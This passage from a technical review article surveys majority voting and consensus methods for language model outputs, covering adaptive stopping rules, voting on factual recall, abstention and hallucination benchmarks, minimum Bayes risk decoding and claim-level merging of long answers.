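votes. For the table this gives 5.2, which matches the peak at five. Real tests contain many levels of difficulty, and *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that the curve can then change direction repeatedly, in theory without end.

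Using the formula requires some questions with known answers, because we can't tell from the votes alone which questions are hard in this sense. A 60–40 split looks the same whether the majority is right or wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) also reports losses for small models on hard science questions, so the losses aren't limited to theory or to GPT-3.5.

### When to stop sampling

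Drawing 40 samples is wasteful when the first few all agree. Adaptive stopping rules check the votes after each sample and stop sampling once the leading answer seems unlikely to be overtaken. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that these rules need only the vote counts, because the order of the votes adds no information about which answer is the mode.

The best-known stopping rule is Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues published in 2023. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains a version that uses only the two highest vote counts, *v*₁ and *v*₂. This version treats the leading answer's true share of the votes for those two answers as an unknown θ, which is initially equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Given the votes, θ follows a Beta distribution with parameters *v*₁ + 1 and *v*₂ + 1, and the program stops sampling when the probability that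 θ exceeds one half passes a threshold.

With a 95% threshold, three matching answers in a row aren't enough (93.8%), but four are (96.9%). Canberra's 6–3 lead over Sydney gives only 82.8%, so sampling would continue.

Adaptive-Consistency reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 7.9 with an accuracy loss below 0.1%, according to *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025). *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also took the model's confidence into account and cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 on five reasoning tests, while staying within 0.4 points of the full vote.

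These rules are convenient approximations. Checking after every sample gives a wrong answer many chances to take a convincing lead by luck, so a rule with a guaranteed error rate has to be much stricter. At a 5% error rate, the rule in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) can't stop before 53 samples even if they all agree, so it saves nothing when the budget is 20 samples.

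Other work changes the rule's goal. *CITE* (2026) tests whether an answer is the single most probable one, an easier requirement than the earlier one of an absolute majority. An answer with probability 0.30 could be the most probable without having a majority. *BARS* (2026) lets the program refuse to answer when the votes are too spread out to identify a winner within the budget.

A stopping rule can only show which answer the model is most likely to give. If the model keeps giving the same false answer, the vote can end after four samples. Finding the mode more reliably can even lower accuracy. On the mixed test in the table above, a rule that found the mode on every question would score 60%, while a fixed vote of five samples scores 71%.

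### What voting adds to reasoning models

Newer models make fewer mistakes on the tests where majority voting first succeeded, so voting has less to correct. Loo tested it with two models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. On MATH500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the smaller Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples.

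Loo concludes that such gains rarely justify the extra tokens, since 15 samples use about 15 times as many. That conclusion is reasonable for everyday use, but going from 98% to 99.6% removes four out of five errors. The study is also small. The Flash-Lite tests used 250 questions, so a single question accounts for 0.4 points. In addition, a second model picked the consensus answer, rather than a program that counted votes. Flash-Lite's slight decline on MATH500 beyond 15 samples could easily come from chance or from that second model.

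Althoubi's comparison is more informative because Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, using the same weights. The study tested two sizes of Qwen3 and four other models, with eight samples for each of 1,171 questions. On MATH500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points with reasoning and 3.5 points without it. But the reasoning models started at about 95% and had less room to improve. Voting removed about a quarter of the single-sample errors in both cases. On the other four tests, it removed 16% of the errors with reasoning and 9% without it.

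Althoubi also found that reasoning had two opposing effects within the Qwen3 pairs. First, wrong answers became more alike, which makes it harder for a right answer with a minority of the votes to win. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Second, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so the pattern of errors could decide the vote on fewer questions.

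The two effects roughly cancelled out overall, but the balance varied between tests. The 8-billion-parameter model answered some GPQA Diamond questions wrong most of the time, and reasoning reduced the share of such questions by a factor of only 1.4, compared with an average of 2.7. When the model reasoned, two of its wrong answers matched 77% of the time.

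## Does voting make short factual answers more accurate?

Most of the evidence for majority voting comes from mathematics, where errors in different chains of reasoning usually lead to different wrong numbers. A question like "Which company produces the Volvo B58?" involves no chain of reasoning. The model either recalls the right name or gives a wrong one, and a wrong name that was likely in the first sample is just as likely in the next.

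### Four cases of knowing

The effect of a vote on a factual question depends on what the model has learned. The probabilities below are invented.

| What the model has learned | Probability of the right answer | Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | Accuracy of a vote with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the fact | 0.97 | 0.01 | 100% |
| It half knows the fact | 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% |
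| It doesn't know, and guesses evenly among 50 names | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% |
| It has learned a falsehood | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0% |

Voting is much more accurate than a single sample only when the right answer is the model's most common one but the model still often gets it wrong. If nearly every sample is right, voting adds little. If the samples are scattered guesses, voting just picks one of them. If the model has learned a falsehood, most samples repeat it, and voting discards the occasional right answer.

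Greedy decoding is harder for voting to beat than a single sample is. When an answer is only a word or two long, the most probable string usually contains the most probable answer, so one greedy run already gets most of the facts the model only partly knows right. Voting can do better mainly when an answer can be worded in several ways or when the model reasons before answering.

Half-known facts seem common. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked for the missing name or date. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a model might know where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

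GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Recall was worst for rare facts. A fact counted as recalled only if more than half of the model's replies to each of the four questions were right, so a vote on those questions would also be right. For every other fact, at least half of the replies to one or more questions were wrong, and a vote on those questions could be right only if the wrong replies were split among different answers. The facts tested were fairly prominent, and models have probably stored a smaller share of obscure ones.

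### Greedy decoding against a vote

Few experiments directly compare greedy decoding with voting on questions of pure recall. The clearest comparison comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which asked three small open models about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, drawing 1,000 samples per question at temperature 1.

| Accuracy (%) | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
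|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority of 1,000 samples | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| At least one of 1,000 samples right | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

Voting over a thousand samples improved on greedy decoding by 0.8 points on average, but made no real difference for Gemma. The average slightly overstates the gain because the researchers left out the roughly 8% of questions on which every sample was right. Returning the most probable sampled string scored 22.3%, about the same as voting, so the choice between the two methods hardly matters for answers this short.

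The same vote scored 8.7 points higher than a single random sample, and greedy decoding alone scored 7.9 points higher. An experiment that compares voting only with a single random sample can therefore show a large gain, most of which greedy decoding would have achieved with a fraction of the compute.

The question about the Volvo B58 comes from this study. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, so a vote would almost certainly return BMW. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations ranked Volvo above BMW. On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though it never appeared in 1,000 samples, so a vote among those samples could not have chosen it.

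Results on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, look much better for voting. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) drew ten samples per question at temperature 0.9. Voting raised accuracy from 62.4% to 72.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 48.1% to 56.1% for Qwen3-8B, and from 85.2% to 86.3% for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen gained more on TriviaQA than on the MATH test (8.0 points compared with 4.8), so voting doesn't always help more with mathematics than with recall.

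However, the baseline was a single output, apparently sampled with the same settings, so greedy decoding might have achieved much of the gain. The small gain for the 70-billion-parameter model also fits the four cases, since that model could already answer most of the questions. In older work, *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) had models recite a relevant passage from memory before answering, and voting over more recitations, up to 20, also tended to improve TriviaQA scores.

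There is little direct evidence on whether voting improves accuracy on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) collected one greedy answer and 20 samples per question for PopQA, TriviaQA and eight other factual datasets, but used the samples to estimate confidence in the greedy answer, not to replace it.

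### When "I don't know" wins the vote

The best evidence on reasoning models comes from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025). They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people search for. Five models answered from memory, and they compared a single sampled answer with votes among 5, 10 and 15 samples.

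Voting barely improved accuracy. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs each gained about one point from five samples and nothing more from 15. OpenAI's o3-mini didn't improve. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, four points with 15 times the computation. These gains are over a single sample, so the advantage over greedy decoding could be even smaller.

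Voting did reduce the number of wrong answers, by 8 points for GPT-5-mini, about 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for the DeepSeek-trained model. The main reason is that "I don't know" can win a vote. Four of the five models were instructed to answer only if they were sure, and GPT-5-mini often declined even without that instruction. If 15 samples contain six replies of "I don't know", four of Smith, three of Jones and two of Brown, the vote returns "I don't know" even though nine samples give a name.

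Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions on which a single sample was wrong but the vote either gave the right answer or abstained. For GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, the vote gave the right answer on 26% of these questions and abstained on 74%. For Qwen3-8B, it abstained on 97%. Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric was the only case in which the vote gave the right answer more often than it abstained, with right answers on 67%.

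### Does reasoning help more than voting?

Reasoning can help models recall facts even when a question needs no step-by-step working. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with reasoning on and off, drawing up to 100 samples per question. Reasoning made it more likely that at least one sample was right, and nearly doubled that chance for Qwen3-32B on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. The paper did not test voting, but with reasoning on, a vote would more often have a right answer to choose from.

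Two further experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest why. In one, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on the SimpleQA questions still rose to 26.2%, from 20.6% without reasoning, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. Accuracy peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

In the other, they extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit. Recalling related facts seems to make the right answer easier to reach, but the model sometimes invents them, and reasoning chains that contained invented facts were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

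Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. For facts the models had not stored, the figure was at most 20%. Reasoning also raised the share of sampled answers that were correct, so it did not work simply by producing more varied guesses. Voting, by contrast, does not change how likely the model is to produce each answer.

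The benefit of reasoning levels off quickly. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, turning reasoning on at its lowest setting raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 20.1% to 41.4%. But across 14 models, reasoning for longer did not consistently improve accuracy. For o4-mini, accuracy barely changed while reasoning tokens increased more than eightfold.

Longer reasoning often produced more wrong answers because the models attempted questions they would otherwise have declined. For the open model gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95% of the new errors came from such questions. In one reasoning chain, the model invented supporting details for a wrong date and went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005".

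Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to reasoning and voting alike. Let *c* be the question, *A* the right answer, *p̂* the trained model and *R̂* the final output of any procedure that does nothing but query that model. Then

$$I(A; \hat{R} \mid c) \;\le\; I(A; \hat{p} \mid c)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The output can't contain more information about the right answer than the model does. If a model has learned nothing about someone's birthday, it has about a 1 in 365 chance of naming the date, and voting among a million samples won't improve the odds. The limit doesn't rule out gains when the model has stored the fact but can't easily recall it, which is where brief reasoning helps.

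### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans designed TruthfulQA around questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. If a model has learned the myth that this causes arthritis, voting should make it repeat the myth more consistently. If voting lowered the model's score, that would be strong evidence that consensus amplifies misconceptions.

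Oh and Lee found small increases instead. For multiple-choice questions, they took the majority of ten samples. For free text, the consensus method shown here compares replies by word overlap, much like MBR decoding. GPT-4.1 judged whether those replies were true.

| TruthfulQA score (%) | Multiple choice, one sample | Multiple choice, majority of 10 | Free text, one sample | Free text, consensus of 10 |
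|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2 | 63.0 | 39.9 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.6 | 75.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.9 | 75.0 | 48.0 | 48.7 |

For these models, consensus corrected more answers than it spoiled, but the averages don't show how many it spoiled. A gain of 5.8 points could mean that it corrected 6% of the answers and spoiled almost none, or corrected 15% and spoiled 9%. The largest model's gains are also small enough to be due to chance, since 1.1 points on a test of 817 questions is about nine questions.

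Results on multiple-choice TruthfulQA do not show that consensus resists popular errors in general. The true answer is among the options, so the test measures recognition more than recall. The benchmark has also been public for years, and a model that has seen the myths debunked may repeat the correction as consistently as an older model repeated the myth. Less famous errors may persist. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Consistent to Detect* that wrong answers repeated in all 15 samples did not become rarer as models grew, on both TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ.

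### Looking the answer up, or declining to answer

Zhao and colleagues' results for GPT-5-mini allow a rough comparison between voting and the alternatives. All changes are in percentage points.

| Change | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 15 samples instead of taking one | about +1 | −8 |
| Turn on brief reasoning | +7.1 | −41.8 |
| Reason for longer, from memory | no consistent gain | more than +15 |
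| Reason for longer, with a search tool | +11.8 | −8.6 |

The search result isn't directly comparable with the other rows because it comes from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions that require combining information from several documents. On the same questions without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of wrong answers by more than 10 points. A search tool can supply facts that the model never learned, which neither reasoning nor voting can do.

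Voting can also help choose between sources. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) describes a method that has a model answer the question several times with each retrieved document, then ranks the documents by how well the answers agree. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, using the top-ranked document gave 77.6% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when a standard ranking model chose the document. The method requires many more calls to the model.

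Declining to answer adds no right answers, but it can remove far more wrong ones than voting does. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones, *p* partly correct ones and *a* abstentions, the two main measures are

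$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it doesn't get right. A guess raises the net score on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort got 39% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of questions wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered only about 22% wrong and had the better net score. If GPT-5 had kept all its right answers but had Haiku's hallucination rate, its wrong answers would have fallen from 49% to 16% of questions. This calculation is optimistic because a more cautious model would also withhold some right answers. Even so, no vote in Zhao and colleagues'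 experiments reduced wrong answers by close to 33 points.

Models now know much more, but they still differ widely in how often they guess. The October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. In its current results, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score of 67 implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong, for a hallucination rate of a little over half. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rate, 4%.

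A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. For example, Artificial Analysis lists the small model LFM3-1.7B third, with a rate of 8%.

Voting probably wouldn't help much with a model like Gemini 4 Argon, which already declines most of the questions it can't answer. It could help a model that guesses more often, if its guesses vary from sample to sample and some of its replies are "I don't know". AA-Omniscience scores only one answer per question, so its results don't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 would repeat the same wrong answer or give a different one each time.

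## How can long answers be combined when no two samples match?

Voting requires a program to count matching answers. If ten samples are ten different biographies, each gets one vote, even if nine give the same birthplace. The program needs another way to find that agreement.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding already handles translations that don't match by comparing whole outputs. *Follow the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky, 2023) extended it to summaries and other kinds of text, and gained 3 to 7 points on ROUGE and BLEU. Those scores measure how much wording a text shares with a human reference, so the gains don't establish that the texts became more accurate.

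### Asking a model to choose

The simplest method is to ask the model to choose a response instead of counting matching answers. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, sampled eight responses, put them all into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. They used that response unchanged as the final answer. If the responses are lists of names and no two lists match, the model can still choose the list whose names recur most often across the samples.

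| Score (%) | Greedy decoding | One random sample | Majority vote | Universal self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PaLM 2-L | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| MATH, PaLM 2-L | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| TruthfulQA free text, PaLM 2-L | 62.1 | 62.9 | – | 67.7 |
| TruthfulQA free text, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.8 | 80.6 | – | 82.5 |

On mathematics, the method nearly matched an ordinary vote without having to extract the answers. On TruthfulQA, where free-text replies can't be tallied as votes, it made replies more truthful according to a model trained to predict human ratings.

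Universal self-consistency works less well with more samples. Going from eight to 16 lowered accuracy on GSM8K, probably because models count imperfectly over a long prompt. Some models also favor whichever response comes first. *Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports this bias in small open models, and found that universal self-consistency lowered Llama 2 7B's share of truthful TruthfulQA answers from 50.7% to 46.3%. Chen and colleagues had shuffled the responses five times and found that the average scores barely changed. That check can't rule out the bias, because always picking the first of eight shuffled responses would also give a steady average. But PaLM 2-L scored well above a random sample, so it wasn't just picking the first response.

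It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from consistency. When Chen and colleagues asked for the "most detailed" summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one, the ROUGE-1 score rose from 40.2 to 42.4, compared with 38.8 for greedy decoding. Summaries that cover more of the reference get higher ROUGE scores, so selecting for detail will score well whether or not the samples agree.

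### Finding the majority more reliably

Oh and Lee designed Latent Self-Consistency to find the majority answer without prompting the model a second time. The method appends six artificial tokens to each response and averages the model's internal representations of them into one embedding. Oh and Lee trained only these tokens, so that embeddings are similar when responses share a final answer and dissimilar when they don't. The method then returns the response most similar to the others, giving the most weight to close matches. This adds less than 1% to the time needed to generate ten responses, while universal self-consistency adds 7% to 18%.

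To check whether each method picks a majority answer, GPT-4.1 identified the most common answer among the ten free-text replies to each TruthfulQA question.

| TruthfulQA free text (%) | One sample | Universal self-consistency | Latent Self-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: in the majority | 73.7 | 81.0 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: true | 39.9 | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B: in the majority | 73.7 | 76.5 | 94.0 |
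| Qwen3-8B: true | 43.6 | 43.1 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: in the majority | 77.4 | 86.5 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: true | 48.0 | 50.6 | 48.8 |

Latent Self-Consistency found the majority answer far more often, but its replies were not consistently more truthful. For the largest model, universal self-consistency scored 1.8 points higher, a difference of about 15 questions that could be due to chance. Oh and Lee suggest that a model asked to choose sometimes reasons its way to a better answer than the majority's. If so, part of the apparent benefit of consensus comes from the model judging the answers on their merits.

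A better selector could also have improved the results only slightly, because a random reply already belonged to the majority about three-quarters of the time, and the majority was often wrong.

### Comparing answers in pairs

MBR decoding can use a language model as its utility function. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) drew 30 responses per prompt and graded them with Prometheus 2, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to grade answers. Given the prompt, a candidate and one of the other responses as a reference, Prometheus 2 grades the candidate from 1 to 5. The method returns the candidate with the highest average grade.

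On AlpacaEval, a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4. Across five Llama models, this method raised the win rate over greedy decoding by 3.6 points on average. When Prometheus graded each response without a reference, the gain was only 1.7 points. Both methods used the same judge and the same number of responses, so using references helped. The pattern held for six judges on a second test, MT-Bench. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the gain on MT-Bench's ten-point scale was 0.41 with references and 0.06 without.

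These tests measure which answer a judge prefers, not whether it is true, and the largest gains came on writing tasks. The method also takes a lot of computation, because 30 responses require 870 comparisons. Wu and colleagues therefore trained models on the selected responses. Llama 2 13B then gained 7.1 points on AlpacaEval with greedy decoding alone.

Embeddings take much less compute, but they can miss differences that affect which answer is better. When Wu and colleagues used a general-purpose embedding model as the utility function, the AlpacaEval win rate was 1.4 points lower than with greedy decoding. They suspect that such models can't detect fine differences between texts on the same subject. Oh and Lee found the same weakness in mathematics. With Llama 3.1 8B, selecting answers by off-the-shelf embeddings got 43.9% of MATH problems right, compared with 52.6% for embeddings they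 trained. COMET's low sensitivity to wrong numbers was an earlier example of the same problem.

Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, combine embeddings with word overlap. Their method, HUMBR, scores two candidates as

$$u(c_i, c_j) = \alpha \cos\bigl(\phi(c_i), \phi(c_j)\bigr) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{ROUGE-L}(c_i, c_j)$$

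where φ turns a text into an embedding, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. With α = 0.6, the embeddings count slightly more. If even the best candidate's average score falls below a threshold, the program declines to answer.

HUMBR was tested on eight responses per question, half from Llama 3.3 70B and half from Gemini 2.0 Flash. On TruthfulQA, 80.3% of its answers were true and informative, compared with 76.5% for universal self-consistency and 69.5% for greedy decoding. On the contract questions of LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, accuracy was 54.2% for HUMBR, 39.2% for universal self-consistency and 35.1% for greedy decoding. The threshold for declining to answer was turned off in these tests, so the results don't measure the effect of declining.

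HUMBR's large advantage on contracts is surprising because neither part of its score is designed to detect a reversed conclusion. "The clause is void" and "The clause is not void" share four words in the same order, so their ROUGE-L score is about 0.89. HUMBR may still choose well if correct responses share more of their reasoning than incorrect ones do, but the benchmark results are also consistent with other explanations.

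Meta, where Fang and colleagues work, uses HUMBR to draft interpretations of regulations for lawyers to check. Four models each produce four drafts at different temperatures. In a blind comparison, legal experts preferred HUMBR's draft to a human-written one in 30 of 37 cases, and to universal self-consistency's draft in 17 of 19. These counts exclude cases where the two reviewers disagreed.

The breakdown of errors is less one-sided. Reviewers found that 28% of the human drafts missed key sections, compared with 0.8% of HUMBR's. But the human lawyers had defined each term once for the whole document, as their drafting rules require, and the reviewers saw only isolated passages, which could leave out those definitions. HUMBR contradicted the source less often (2.5% against 4.7%) but included references without a citation more often (25.2% against 12.4%). Many of those were numbers that the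 model had calculated and that did not appear in the regulation.

Fang and colleagues also estimate the risk that enough drafts are wrong at once to reach the threshold. With 16 drafts, each wrong 10% of the time, and a threshold of 0.7, the risk is about one in 100 million if all the drafts are independent. It rises to about one in 10,000 if drafts from the same model have an error correlation of 0.5. Both figures assume that different models make mistakes independently, so they understate the risk for any misconception that all four models have learned.

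### When the winner is a compromise

Averaging over all the samples can also favor an answer that nobody would want. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps disconnecting. The prompt asks for either a list of repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Some samples contain steps and others contain an email. Standard MBR decoding picked a response that mixed the two, because that response partly resembled every other sample.

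To measure how often MBR decoding chooses a poor example of a given form, they generated 350,000 responses to 3,000 prompts, deliberately varying the form to include sentences, lists and tables. MBR decoding chose the same response that it would have chosen from responses of that form alone in 36% of cases with BERTScore as the utility function and in 48% with BLEURT.

One remedy is to group the samples and run MBR decoding only within the largest group, which raised the two figures by 37 and 28 points. Another is to ignore any comparison that scores below a cut-off, so that very different samples can't influence the choice. On single-turn MT-Bench questions, the cut-off raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76% to 90%, but it slightly lowered results on AlpacaEval and longer conversations.

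Samples can also disagree about facts. If half of them date an event to 1970 and half to 1980, a reply that mentions both years may score highest. That reply might fairly express the model's uncertainty, or it might confusingly state both dates as fact.

### Voting on separate claims

Any method that selects a whole answer also selects its mistakes, and it discards whatever the other samples got right. Counting claims avoids both problems in principle. Suppose a model writes three short biographies of an invented engineer, Ada Holm:

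1. Ada Holm was born in Bergen. She designed the Sund Bridge. She retired in 1970.
2. Ada Holm was born in Bergen. She studied in Zurich. She won the Lund Medal.
3. Ada Holm was born in Oslo. She designed the Sund Bridge. She won the Lund Medal.

| Claim | Votes | True? | Result of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Bergen | 2 | Yes | Kept |
| Designed the Sund Bridge | 2 | Yes | Kept |
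| Won the Lund Medal | 2 | No | Kept |
| Studied in Zurich | 1 | Yes | Lost |
| Born in Oslo | 1 | No | Removed |
| Retired in 1970 | 1 | No | Removed |

The merged biography says that Holm was born in Bergen, designed the bridge and won the medal, a combination that appears in none of the samples. Two of its three claims are true, compared with five of the nine in the samples. The vote removed two errors, but it also removed the true claim about Zurich and kept the false one about the medal. Lowering the threshold to one vote would restore the Zurich claim, but it would also restore both errors and give Holm two birthplaces.

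Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, automated this with 50 samples per question:

1. Split each sample into sentences, and treat each sentence as a claim.
2. Group sentences with similar embeddings.
3. Discard groups with too few sentences.
4. Take the longest sentence from each remaining group, and have the model combine them into one answer.

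They tested it on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need several facts to answer. With this method, ChatGPT's answers contained 44.1% of the expected facts, up from 37.1% for a single sample and 39.1% for the best whole sample chosen using the same groups. For Llama 2 70B, the three figures were 38.8%, 28.7% and 33.2%.

These scores reward completeness and don't penalize false additions, and the merged answers were about twice as long as single samples. When the researchers used the votes only to remove claims from one ChatGPT sample, the score fell slightly, to 36.2%, so the gain came from adding facts. Checking each group against Wikipedia instead of voting gave about the same scores (45.0% for ChatGPT and 39.3% for Llama 2). That suggests repetition is a reasonable guide to which facts to include, but it doesn't show how many of the included claims were false.

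LongFact, a test that asks for long descriptions of people, places and other subjects, measures both accuracy and completeness. A grader splits each answer into claims and checks them, and an answer with 128 true claims gets full marks for completeness. Cheng and colleagues used LongFact to compare several earlier methods. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Claims that are true (%) | Completeness (%) |
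|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 90.0 | 70.7 |
| Select the most consistent answer (universal self-consistency) | 89.7 | 71.8 |
| Select the answer whose claims have the most support | 92.5 | 68.0 |
| Rewrite the answer from well-supported claims | 91.8 | 47.7 |
| Rewrite the answer from passages the samples share | 92.5 | 47.3 |

Both rewriting methods raised accuracy by about two points but lost about a third of the true claims. Like the vote on Ada Holm, they discard true details that appear in only one sample. Selecting the answer with the best-supported claims was as accurate and lost far fewer true claims.

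That selection method also provides the clearest evidence here that repeated claims are more likely to be true. It raised accuracy modestly for all six models tested, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, while completeness fell by 0.2 to 2.7 points. It also took about 80 times as long per token as greedy decoding, because it checked every claim against every sample.

### Computing an answer that no sample contains

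When the answer is a set of items, a program can calculate the best consensus directly. Tomov and colleagues start from the Hamming distance, which counts the items that are in one set but not in the other. Let *p* be the fraction of samples that include an item. Including the item disagrees with a fraction 1 − *p* of the samples, and leaving it out disagrees with a fraction *p*. The distance is smallest on average if the program keeps exactly those items for which

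$$1 - p \le p, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

So the majority rule used for Ada Holm is the best possible rule if a missing item and a wrong item count as equally bad.

Suppose three samples answer the question of which planets have rings. One says Saturn, Jupiter and Uranus, another says Saturn, Jupiter and Neptune, and the third says Saturn, Uranus and Neptune. All four planets appear in at least two samples, so the program returns all four, which is the correct answer even though no sample gave it. This list differs from each sample by one planet, so its average distance from the samples is 1, compared with 1.33 for each of the samples.

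If one sample had instead named only Jupiter, another only Uranus and the third only Neptune, no planet would have appeared in at least half of the samples, and the program would have returned nothing, even though all three samples were right. Tomov and colleagues describe an empty answer as a useful way to abstain when the model is uncertain.

They tested the rule with 20 samples per question on MAQA, whose questions have several correct answers. Across four Gemma and Qwen models, the rule reduced the distance from the correct set by 16% to 21% compared with greedy decoding. But F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing items, rose by only 0.008 to 0.020. Much of the reduction in distance probably came from dropping doubtful items, and F1 rewards that less when some of those items are correct.

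The same rule works for summaries if a program first converts each one into a list of relations, such as (Paris, is the capital of, France). The rule keeps the relations found in at least half of the summaries, and the program turns them back into text. The resulting summaries scored 0.86 to 0.89 across the four models on AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source article supports a summary. Greedy summaries scored 0.80 to 0.85, and single samples chosen by MBR decoding on the same relations scored 0.84 to 0.87. Tomov and colleagues warn that turning a computed answer back into text is not always feasible, so the method suits tasks where a list or graph is more useful than prose.

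Voting on each part separately can also produce an impossible whole. Suppose the three biographies had given Ada Holm's dates:

| | Born | Died | Age at death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 1920 | 1980 | 60 |
| Sample 2 | 1920 | 1985 | 65 |
| Sample 3 | 1915 | 1980 | 65 |
| Majority | 1920 | 1980 | 65 |

A majority vote can produce an inconsistent answer even when every sample is consistent. More samples wouldn't necessarily help, because the vote doesn't compare claims with one another. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025), which merges diagrams by majority vote, argues that consensus methods relying only on language models are unsuitable when the result must satisfy strict constraints. A program has to enforce those constraints.

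### Combining the samples during generation

Cheng and colleagues avoid splitting and merging by using the samples while the model writes a new answer. For each sample, their program builds an input that contains the question, the sample, and the question again with an instruction to answer it once more. It runs all of these inputs in parallel. At each step it adds up the log-probabilities that they give to every possible next token, and chooses

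$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y_t} \sum_{j} \log P(y_t \mid \text{question}, r_j, \text{question}, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

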